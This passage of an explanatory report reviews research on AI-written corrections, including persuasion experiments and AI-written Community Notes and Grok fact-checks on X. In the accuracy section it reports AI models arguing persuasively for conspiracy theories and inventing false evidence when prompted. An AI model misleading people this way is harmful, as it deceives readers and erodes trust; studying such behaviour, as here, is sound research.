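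On Reddit, 88% of the people invited didn't take part, so the results may not apply to them. Their absence can't explain the lack of an effect among those who did take part, because the control group had also agreed to participate. Willingness can't explain the results on X either, because nobody there had to agree to receive a reply. In Nigeria, the reduction was significant among people whose earlier posts had been less hateful than the median, but not among the more hateful half. This hints that the worst offenders are the hardest to influence, though a significant result in only one half doesn't prove that the halves differ.

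The completed field experiments all used models far behind those of late 2026, such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. Newer models may write better replies, but it's not clear that poor writing was the main obstacle to changing behavior. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality between its replies and Llama 3's. On Reddit, later participants talked to GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, and their behavior didn't change significantly either. Civilbot's readers still complained of "AI-like" phrasing from GPT-5. Only a new field experiment could show whether a current model does better.

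Finally, Twitter has changed since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and Bär and colleagues cite reports that it has become more hostile. They modeled their generic messages on those of Hangartner and colleagues, whose appeal to empathy had led more people to delete their posts. In 2024, the generic empathy messages seemed to have the opposite effect, and the margin of error rules out an increase close to the earlier 8.4 points. AI can't be responsible for that reversal, because people wrote both sets of messages. The wording could explain it, since the earlier appeals named the group under attack, while the later ones spoke of hurtful language in general. The two experiments also selected their users differently. A more hostile platform can't fully explain the weak effects, because the conversations on Reddit also failed to change behavior, and the Nigerian campaign reduced hateful posts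 on X after Musk had taken over.

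## Can AI-written messages change what people believe?

In surveys and laboratory experiments, AI-written messages can change people's beliefs, often by about ten points on a 100-point scale. It's much less certain that a reply on a live platform does the same, because the large experiments on X and Reddit measured people's behavior rather than their beliefs.

### How researchers measure persuasion

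Suppose some parents rate the statement "The town pool has too much chlorine" from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They read a correction, answer again, and their average falls from 80 to 68. The correction may not deserve credit for all 12 points. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, and answering the same question twice can prompt second thoughts. Researchers therefore randomly assign other people to a control group, which reads nothing or discusses something unrelated, and subtract its change:

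effect = average change with the message − average change in the control group

If the control group falls by 2 points, the effect is 10 percentage points. Some researchers compare only the final answers, which also works because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. To find out whether the change lasts, they ask the same people again weeks later.

The average change in belief, measured in points, is different from the percentage of people who change sides. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in the control group. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side. Most of the others still leaned toward the theory, though many were less sure of it.

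### Conspiracy theories

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, for example from 80 to 64, and the effect lasted at least two months. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

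In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. The researchers had discovered that their published analysis hadn't consistently applied the article's screening rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but they still show a lasting 20% reduction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results.

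Later experiments extended the method to other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found a lasting reduction in those beliefs and more favorable views of Jews. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that answered their specific claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Many of these studies share authors, but a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany also found that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

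Just after a major event, a model has few facts to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). The conversations reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more, respectively, than unrelated chats did. Because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts than usual and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

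The researchers then tested whether the conversations made people more skeptical about the next event. Two months after the Trump shooting, police charged a second man with trying to assassinate Trump. Those who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, a difference that only just reached significance.

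### Political opinions

Conspiracy theories are an unusual target because there is usually strong evidence against them. On political questions, reasonable people can disagree even when they have the same facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade participants of an assigned position in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

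The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the position. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Research cited in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI have also changed people's support for presidential candidates.

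### One message or a conversation?

Most online replies are single messages, and three of these studies compared a conversation with a single text. The table shows the effects relative to a control group. The single-text figures in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows are calculated from the differences the researchers reported.

| Experiment | Conversation | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, GPT-4o | 10.1 points | 7.2 (200-word message) |
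| Political opinions, GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 (200-word message) |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 10.3 (message tailored to the person) |
| Trump shooting | 7.0 | 1.4 (list of known facts) |
| Kirk killing | 7.5 | 1.0 (list of known facts) |

A persuasive message had between two-thirds and four-fifths of the effect of a conversation. The tailored message in *Just the Facts* was an estimated 79% as effective, but the plausible range is 58% to 101%, so Costello and colleagues can't rule out that it worked as well as a conversation.

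Other research supports the use of single messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants in total, in which reading AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for conversation, but it was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

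The lists of facts did far worse than the persuasive messages. They were the same for everyone and left readers to work out what the facts meant for their own theory. The comparison is imperfect because the lists concerned breaking news about which little was known. Still, it suggests a correction should connect its evidence to the claim. For the pool, a correction could say "chlorine was between 1.6 and 2.1, and the limit is 3" instead of just linking to the test log.

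Real replies are also shorter than the messages in these experiments. The pool correction drafted earlier has about 45 words, while Hackenburg and colleagues' messages had 200. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be brief cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening its effect, but 588 words is still very long for a reply to a neighbor.

### What makes a message more persuasive

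Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features separately. These are the average differences each one made:

| What they changed | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, commercial models | 0.6 |
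| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers put in prompts, the one emphasizing facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing (a sympathetic exchange of personal experiences) and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, though both have a good reputation among human persuaders. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so the claims may not have caused the gain.

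*Just the Facts* tests this more directly, because Costello and colleagues removed one element of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by 11.6 when the AI was told to inform people rather than persuade them. It fell by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the effect of the standard conversation.

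**Model size.** Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

**Training for persuasion.** The most effective method was to choose among drafts, as Hong and colleagues did for counterspeech. At each turn, a model trained on earlier conversations picked, from at least 12 replies, the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the older GPT-4o. A group can do this without a large company's resources, but it needs data on which replies changed minds.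 Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 56,000 conversations with beliefs rated before and after, whereas a volunteer group usually has only likes and angry comments.

**Personalization.** Giving the model information about the person added less than one point, however the researchers supplied it. This is surprising if most scholars think tailoring messages to individuals works, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports. One possible explanation is that people reveal their reasons during a conversation anyway, so the model gains little from knowing them in advance.

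Answering a person's argument is also different from appealing to their character. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI answered people's arguments, which a writer can do using only the post and the thread. Hopkins and colleagues compared conversations tailored to information with others tailored to people's values and found no significant difference. So for a correction, searching through someone's old posts offers a small gain at best and carries the privacy risks described earlier.

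### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate, but several of the settings that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims made by the most persuasive models, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 in the last experiment. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

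The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Persuasion would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9. The number of checkable claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%. Each conversation would then contain between six and seven inaccurate claims, up from about one.

The false claims don't seem to explain why the messages persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims didn't predict a larger effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model pushed to supply facts runs out of accurate ones.

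Unfortunately, false claims don't seem to put people off either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for it or against it. In the first two of four experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to lie. In the third, it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. All three used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims (for / against) |
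|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against. With the instruction, the AI was much less effective at misleading people, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing the other side. Its debunking conversations did not become significantly less persuasive.

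The fourth experiment used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and only 3.6% of its claims were false when it was instructed to promote them. For the other three models, the figure ranged from 41% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3 Pro). A persuasive model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on its developer's choices as well as on the user's prompt.

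Someone drafting a correction should tell the model to be accurate, since this makes the message little or no less persuasive. The reviewer still has to check the result. If 4% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 11.5% of messages with three claims will contain at least one false claim, as will about 39% of messages with 12 claims. Adding more facts may make a correction more convincing, but opponents can use a single mistake to dismiss the rest.

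Accurate statements can support a false conclusion, so checking each claim separately isn't enough. Even with the accuracy instruction, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, often by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A correction based on the pool's log could mislead in the same way if the log doesn't cover the day the girl swam.

### A truthful bot in a small network

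People online usually see a correction alongside other people's opinions. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, an experiment with 1,265 participants between October and December 2024. Participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, and explained why. They then saw three responses and could change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while one came from a bot in the treatment group.

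The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it whether the statement was true, and it searched more than 70,000 news articles for support. It then tailored its answer to the news sources and style of argument it predicted the participant would prefer. Participants knew they might encounter a bot, but the site didn't label the bot's response.

People who saw the bot's response moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The difference of 0.25 points is about 6% of the scale's range. One table in the paper swaps the two groups' figures, but the text and charts both show that the bot helped.

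The experiment doesn't show that personalization caused the improvement, because no group saw an unpersonalized bot. It also doesn't test whether a model can work out what is true, since the bot already had the answer. A well-informed human participant might have done just as well.

After each of three rounds, participants also chose three of six accounts to follow. In the treatment group, 70% followed the bot at least once. Choosing at random would include the bot half the time in any single round, which makes that figure less impressive. About 38% followed it in all three rounds, although this may partly reflect inertia, since people kept following an account until they removed it.

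Proma and colleagues also report that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (completely accurate) to 4 (completely inaccurate), the accounts people followed averaged 1.55 with the bot and 2.02 without it. But the researchers left the most accurate account out of each person's average, and that was the bot for anyone who followed it. For example, someone in the control group who follows three people scoring 0, 2 and 4 gets an average of 3 after the best score is left out. Someone in the treatment group who follows the bot and two typical people from the same pool gets an average of 2. The calculation could therefore produce a gap even if everyone chose at random.

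### Why the effects may be smaller on a live platform

All of these experiments took place in surveys or on sites that researchers had built, usually with paid participants. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns on average. The researchers doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey. When Foote and colleagues' bot invited Reddit users to talk without pay, only 12% agreed.

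A single reply takes less time to read, but people can scroll past it. Suppose one in ten people who see a correction read it to the end, and it changes their belief by ten points. If it has no effect on the others, the average effect among everyone who sees it is one point. The people who choose to read it may also have already doubted the claim.

The researchers also select who takes part. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 2,082 people started and the analysis covers 903. Some exclusions make sense, since a person who doesn't believe a conspiracy theory can't stop believing it. But Costello and colleagues also excluded 483 people for using a phone, even though many people read social media on their phones. Of the remaining participants, 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those assigned to the single message.

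A survey is also a calmer place to change one's mind, because participants explain their beliefs in private. On the town's page, the parent would have to back down in front of the neighbors, some of whom might accuse the person who posted the correction of working for the council. Such accusations can make a correction less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

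Participants may also say what they think researchers want to hear, although Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite evidence that this is a minor problem in online experiments. In their fourth experiment, they asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation with the AI. After the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. But nobody published anything, and the field experiments on toxic users showed that good intentions can be a poor predictor of behavior.

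To measure how much a reply changes beliefs on a live platform, researchers would have to randomly choose which users are shown it and then survey both groups, including people who scrolled past it.

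## How do AI-written corrections perform on X?

Most of the field evidence on AI-written corrections comes from X, where these corrections take two main forms. Software can propose Community Notes, but human raters decide whether other users see them. Grok, X's chatbot, answers people who ask whether a post is true, and nobody checks its answer first. Most of this evidence is about whether people find a correction helpful or accurate, not whether it changed their minds.

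### How a note gets shown

Suppose someone posts on X that the refugee hostel will cost each household $400. A note on that post goes through four steps:

1. A contributor proposes a short note with a source, such as the page of the town budget that puts the cost at $3.
2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can also tick reasons, such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed".
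3. An algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score.
4. If the score is high enough, X shows the note to everyone under the post. If it is low enough, X classes the note as not helpful. Otherwise the note waits for more ratings, and only contributors see it.

Notes generally need at least five ratings before X can class them as not helpful and ten before X can show them, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system. Most notes are never classed as either helpful or not helpful.

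The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the system, describes how it predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is how generous a person's ratings usually are. The rater factor represents the person's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. In practice it matches political ideology closely, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. The note factor is how strongly a note appeals to one side. The note intercept, which is the helpfulness score, is the approval that the other terms can't explain. X shows a note when this score reaches about 0.4, according to the news site Indicator.

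In an invented example, Note A gives the $3 figure and its source, and Note B adds that any decent town can afford it. Both get ratings from 90 people who favor the hostel (rater factor +1) and 10 who oppose it (−1). The overall mean is 0.4, and all the rater intercepts are 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 supporters | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from 10 opponents | 0.9 | 0.2 |
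| Average rating from all 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.4 |
| Note intercept (helpfulness score) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For Note B, the model predicts 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.4) = 1.0 for supporters and 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.4) = 0.2 for opponents, which matches their ratings. Note B would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes much of the note's support to the raters' viewpoint, so X shows only Note A. Another thousand supporters wouldn't change this, because Note B's score can rise only if opponents like it too.

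The real algorithm also pulls every score toward zero, especially when a note has few ratings. If this pull were as strong as two extra ratings that put the note's intercept at zero, Note A's score after n ratings would be 0.5 × n/(n + 2), which is 0.36 after five ratings (too low) and 0.42 after ten.

Requiring opposing raters to agree on a note checks it for slant, and only indirectly for accuracy. The requirement can also block good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. Bad notes can still spread without approval. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based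 a tweet on it.

### An AI note writer, step by step

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run software that proposes notes. These AI writers can't rate notes, and raters see their notes labeled as AI-written. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the trial notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a classifier checks whether they address the post's claim without adding opinion.

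Ratings determine how many notes an AI writer can publish. X calculates a hit rate by subtracting the number of notes classed as not helpful from the number shown, then dividing by the total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The raters therefore do the job of a reviewer who checks an organization's own replies, and a writer whose notes do poorly loses access to the raters.

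Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these writers and published how it works. It starts with a post that enough users have flagged as misleading, along with its images and any post it quotes or replies to. Grok then searches the web and X for evidence. Li and Bakker instruct it to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for information about the author and the replies, which can reveal that a post is a joke.

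Next, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini screened the posts. It rejected 29.0% because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence. For the rest, it drafted a note from the post and the search results. Filters checked the links, the length and whether the note sounded opinionated, and the software then submitted it without human review.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, although only about half of the posts had one. Li and Bakker compared the two using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people:

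| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Classed as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| "Helpful" ratings from neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Raters liked the AI notes better, yet X showed fewer of them. One reason is that people can write a note as soon as they see a post, while an AI writer has to wait for users to flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes get more ratings, and a note with few ratings gets a lower score.

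Li and Bakker dealt with this unequal exposure in two main ways. They first analyzed individual ratings, accounting for which people had rated which notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. A version of the model that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale implies that people far to the right preferred the human notes. The paper therefore slightly overstates the advantage when it describes it as holding "across the political spectrum".

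They then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's algorithm again. The average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a statistically significant difference. X would have shown 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, which was not a significant difference. Both percentages are low because this method discards most of the ratings.

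Among notes that appeared within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, again with no significant difference. With similar exposure, this AI writer was about as likely as people to get a note shown. The evidence that its notes were better is weaker. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favored the AI and 13.2% favored the human.

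Raters ticked good sources and neutral language as reasons more often for AI notes than for human notes, and bias and speculation less often. But when they found some fault, they marked the note as unneeded in 36.6% of ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The system sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. Its advantage over human notes was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

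### Why the studies disagree

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reached a more favorable result. It covers every note from September 2025 to late March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction that spring. But *Characterizing AI fact-checkers and their contributions on Community Notes* (Gong and Wu, May 2026) found AI notes less helpful than those of expert contributors.

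| | Period | Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | One AI writer and people, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell | Sept. 2025–March 2026 | All AI writers and all people, any post | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Feb.–May 2026 | All AI writers and all people, any post | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The choice of posts explains much of the disagreement. The human rate rises from 8.9% to 18.0% when the comparison covers only posts that Li and Bakker's software had answered. Many users had flagged those posts, and the software had filtered out those it classified as harmless or impossible to check. Human notes on other posts also cover cryptocurrency scams and obscure posts that few raters see. Purnell's figures show that an AI note was more likely to appear than a typical human note, but not that it would have done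 better on the same post.

AI notes can easily beat the human average and still be worse than the experts' notes, because most people who write notes are not very successful. Among those active in June 2026, only 3.5% met X's standard for a "top writer". Results also vary between AI writers. In Purnell's data, the busiest AI account had 23.5% of its notes shown, while two small ones did worse than the average person when counting only notes that received a verdict.

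Finally, the AI writers have changed. By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then write up to three drafts each, and several filters screen the drafts. One filter compares screenshots of the post and the source to confirm that a supposedly old photo is the same in both. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

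Miller and colleagues report that this system did better than even the top human writers. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, X showed a larger share of the Community Writer's notes than of any other group's. Of all ratings on the system's notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for top writers. The 29% figure is partly due to the early deletions, which keep weak notes from collecting more ratings. The team evaluated its own product and didn't compare notes on the same posts. Still, an expert advantage found in spring 2026 may not have lasted until the summer.

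### Notes that AI drafts and people improve

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note when a successful contributor flags a post. Others rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides which to include in the next version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written up to early May, which covered 10,600 posts.

GPT-5.5 sorted the suggestions by type. The most common disputed a claim (40.1%), argued about whether the post needed a note (21.4%) or asked for more context (15.7%). Grok adopted specific suggestions more often than vague ones. It adopted 37.7% of criticisms of a source and 31.3% of editing suggestions, but only 1.2% of moral or personal judgments. Some people objected to AI writing notes at all, and Grok acted on 4% of those comments.

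On average, both the final and best versions of a note had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more. Individual notes often got worse before they got better. When Grok adopted a suggestion disputing a claim, the score rose by about 0.085 more than after other revisions, a useful gain given that the helpfulness threshold is around 0.4. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements.

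These gains may overstate what the feedback achieved. Grok is more likely to replace a draft that scored badly, and very low scores tend to rise the next time anyway. The best of several versions will also look better than the first even if the scores vary only by chance. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so the two scores often come from different people. A fairer test would randomly assign some drafts to a revision that ignores the suggestions.

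Whatever the cause, the improvement was rarely enough to get a note shown. X showed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, far below the rates for notes that AI or people wrote alone. The typical Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for purely human notes and 12 for purely AI notes. Five is half the number a note generally needs to be shown, and each new version has to collect ratings from scratch. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward and inviting the same raters back.

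The feature still has some use despite the low rate, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note. The posts may also have been harder to correct. But when an organization asks volunteers to improve AI drafts, each round of revision uses up some of their attention, and most of them won't return for the next one.

### Asking Grok

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

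In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because two careful people can disagree about whether a claim is misleading or merely exaggerated. On posts that both bots checked, their verdicts matched in 52.6% of cases and were opposite ("true" versus "false") in 13.6%.

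Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The way a platform sets up a model can therefore matter as much as the model. These figures are all from 2025, and newer versions may be more accurate. Breaking news is particularly difficult. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers when X was full of AI-generated depictions of strikes and recycled war footage.

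Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers named the source, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok, but not to Perplexity. People who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were also much more likely to be Republicans, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic. If a group posts Grok's verdict to settle an argument, many readers may judge it by what they already think of Grok.

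People may also call on Grok to avoid abuse. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, sampled 100 replies that corrected false claims about elections, climate change, vaccines, immigration and mass shootings. Half were corrections people wrote in their own words, and in the rest they quoted Grok or asked it to check the claim. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections (72%) received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

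The difference is too large to be chance, but Grok may not be the cause. The question "Grok, is this true?" would probably provoke less anger than "This is false" even if nobody answered it. People who turn to Grok may also be more polite to begin with. The study counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so it missed any insults aimed at Grok. It also included only corrections that had received a reply, so the 72% figure doesn't apply to corrections in general. A better comparison would use the same wording in both groups and randomly assign who attributes it to Grok.

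### Do AI notes drive volunteers away?

The number of volunteers was already falling before X admitted AI writers in September 2025. Indicator describes research that found 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. The share of notes that X showed also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. AI writers therefore can't have started the decline, though they could make it worse.

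Volunteers might be discouraged if AI notes take up raters' time and fewer human notes appear. The same research compared people whose first note scored just above or just below the threshold for being shown, and found that having the note shown made them 5% more likely to write another. That effect is too small to drive many people away. If the share of newcomers whose first note appears fell from 10% to 5%, the number who wrote a second would drop by only about 0.25%.

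AI notes also put less strain on raters than you would expect from how many there are. Purnell calculates that people gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for every human-written note. But raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months, which took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time if each rating took a minute and a half.

A more direct threat is that AI may discourage people from writing notes by getting there first. This didn't seem to happen in the early months. Between September 2025 and February 2026, monthly AI notes rose from 93 to 8,109, while human notes rose from 59,880 to 69,401. Mantzarlis wrote in November, in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025), that bots weren't replacing humans yet. By May 2026, Indicator was reporting that eight bots wrote half of the notes.

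Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that people now write fewer notes that end up being shown than they did before. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, everyone else wrote 48% of the new total, or about 0.89 times the original number. "Everyone else" includes other AI writers, so the number written by people would have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months, and the earlier decline in volunteers could explain some of the drop.

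In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a shown note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Perhaps nobody would have written a note on those posts, in which case the AI added something, or perhaps someone would have but the AI was faster. X could find out by keeping AI writers away from a random sample of posts and counting the human notes that appear there.

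People still cover posts that AI writers miss. In June, 30% of posts with a shown note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and those that call for subtle judgment. AI writers also rely on other people's work, since they often cite news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters and Snopes. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI note writers as a support for their work but not a replacement. If most notes came from a few systems, a shared blind spot or an outage would also affect far more corrections than losing any one volunteer.

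### What corrected users do next

A note can limit how far a misleading post spreads. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them. These effects might seem likely to make people more careful.

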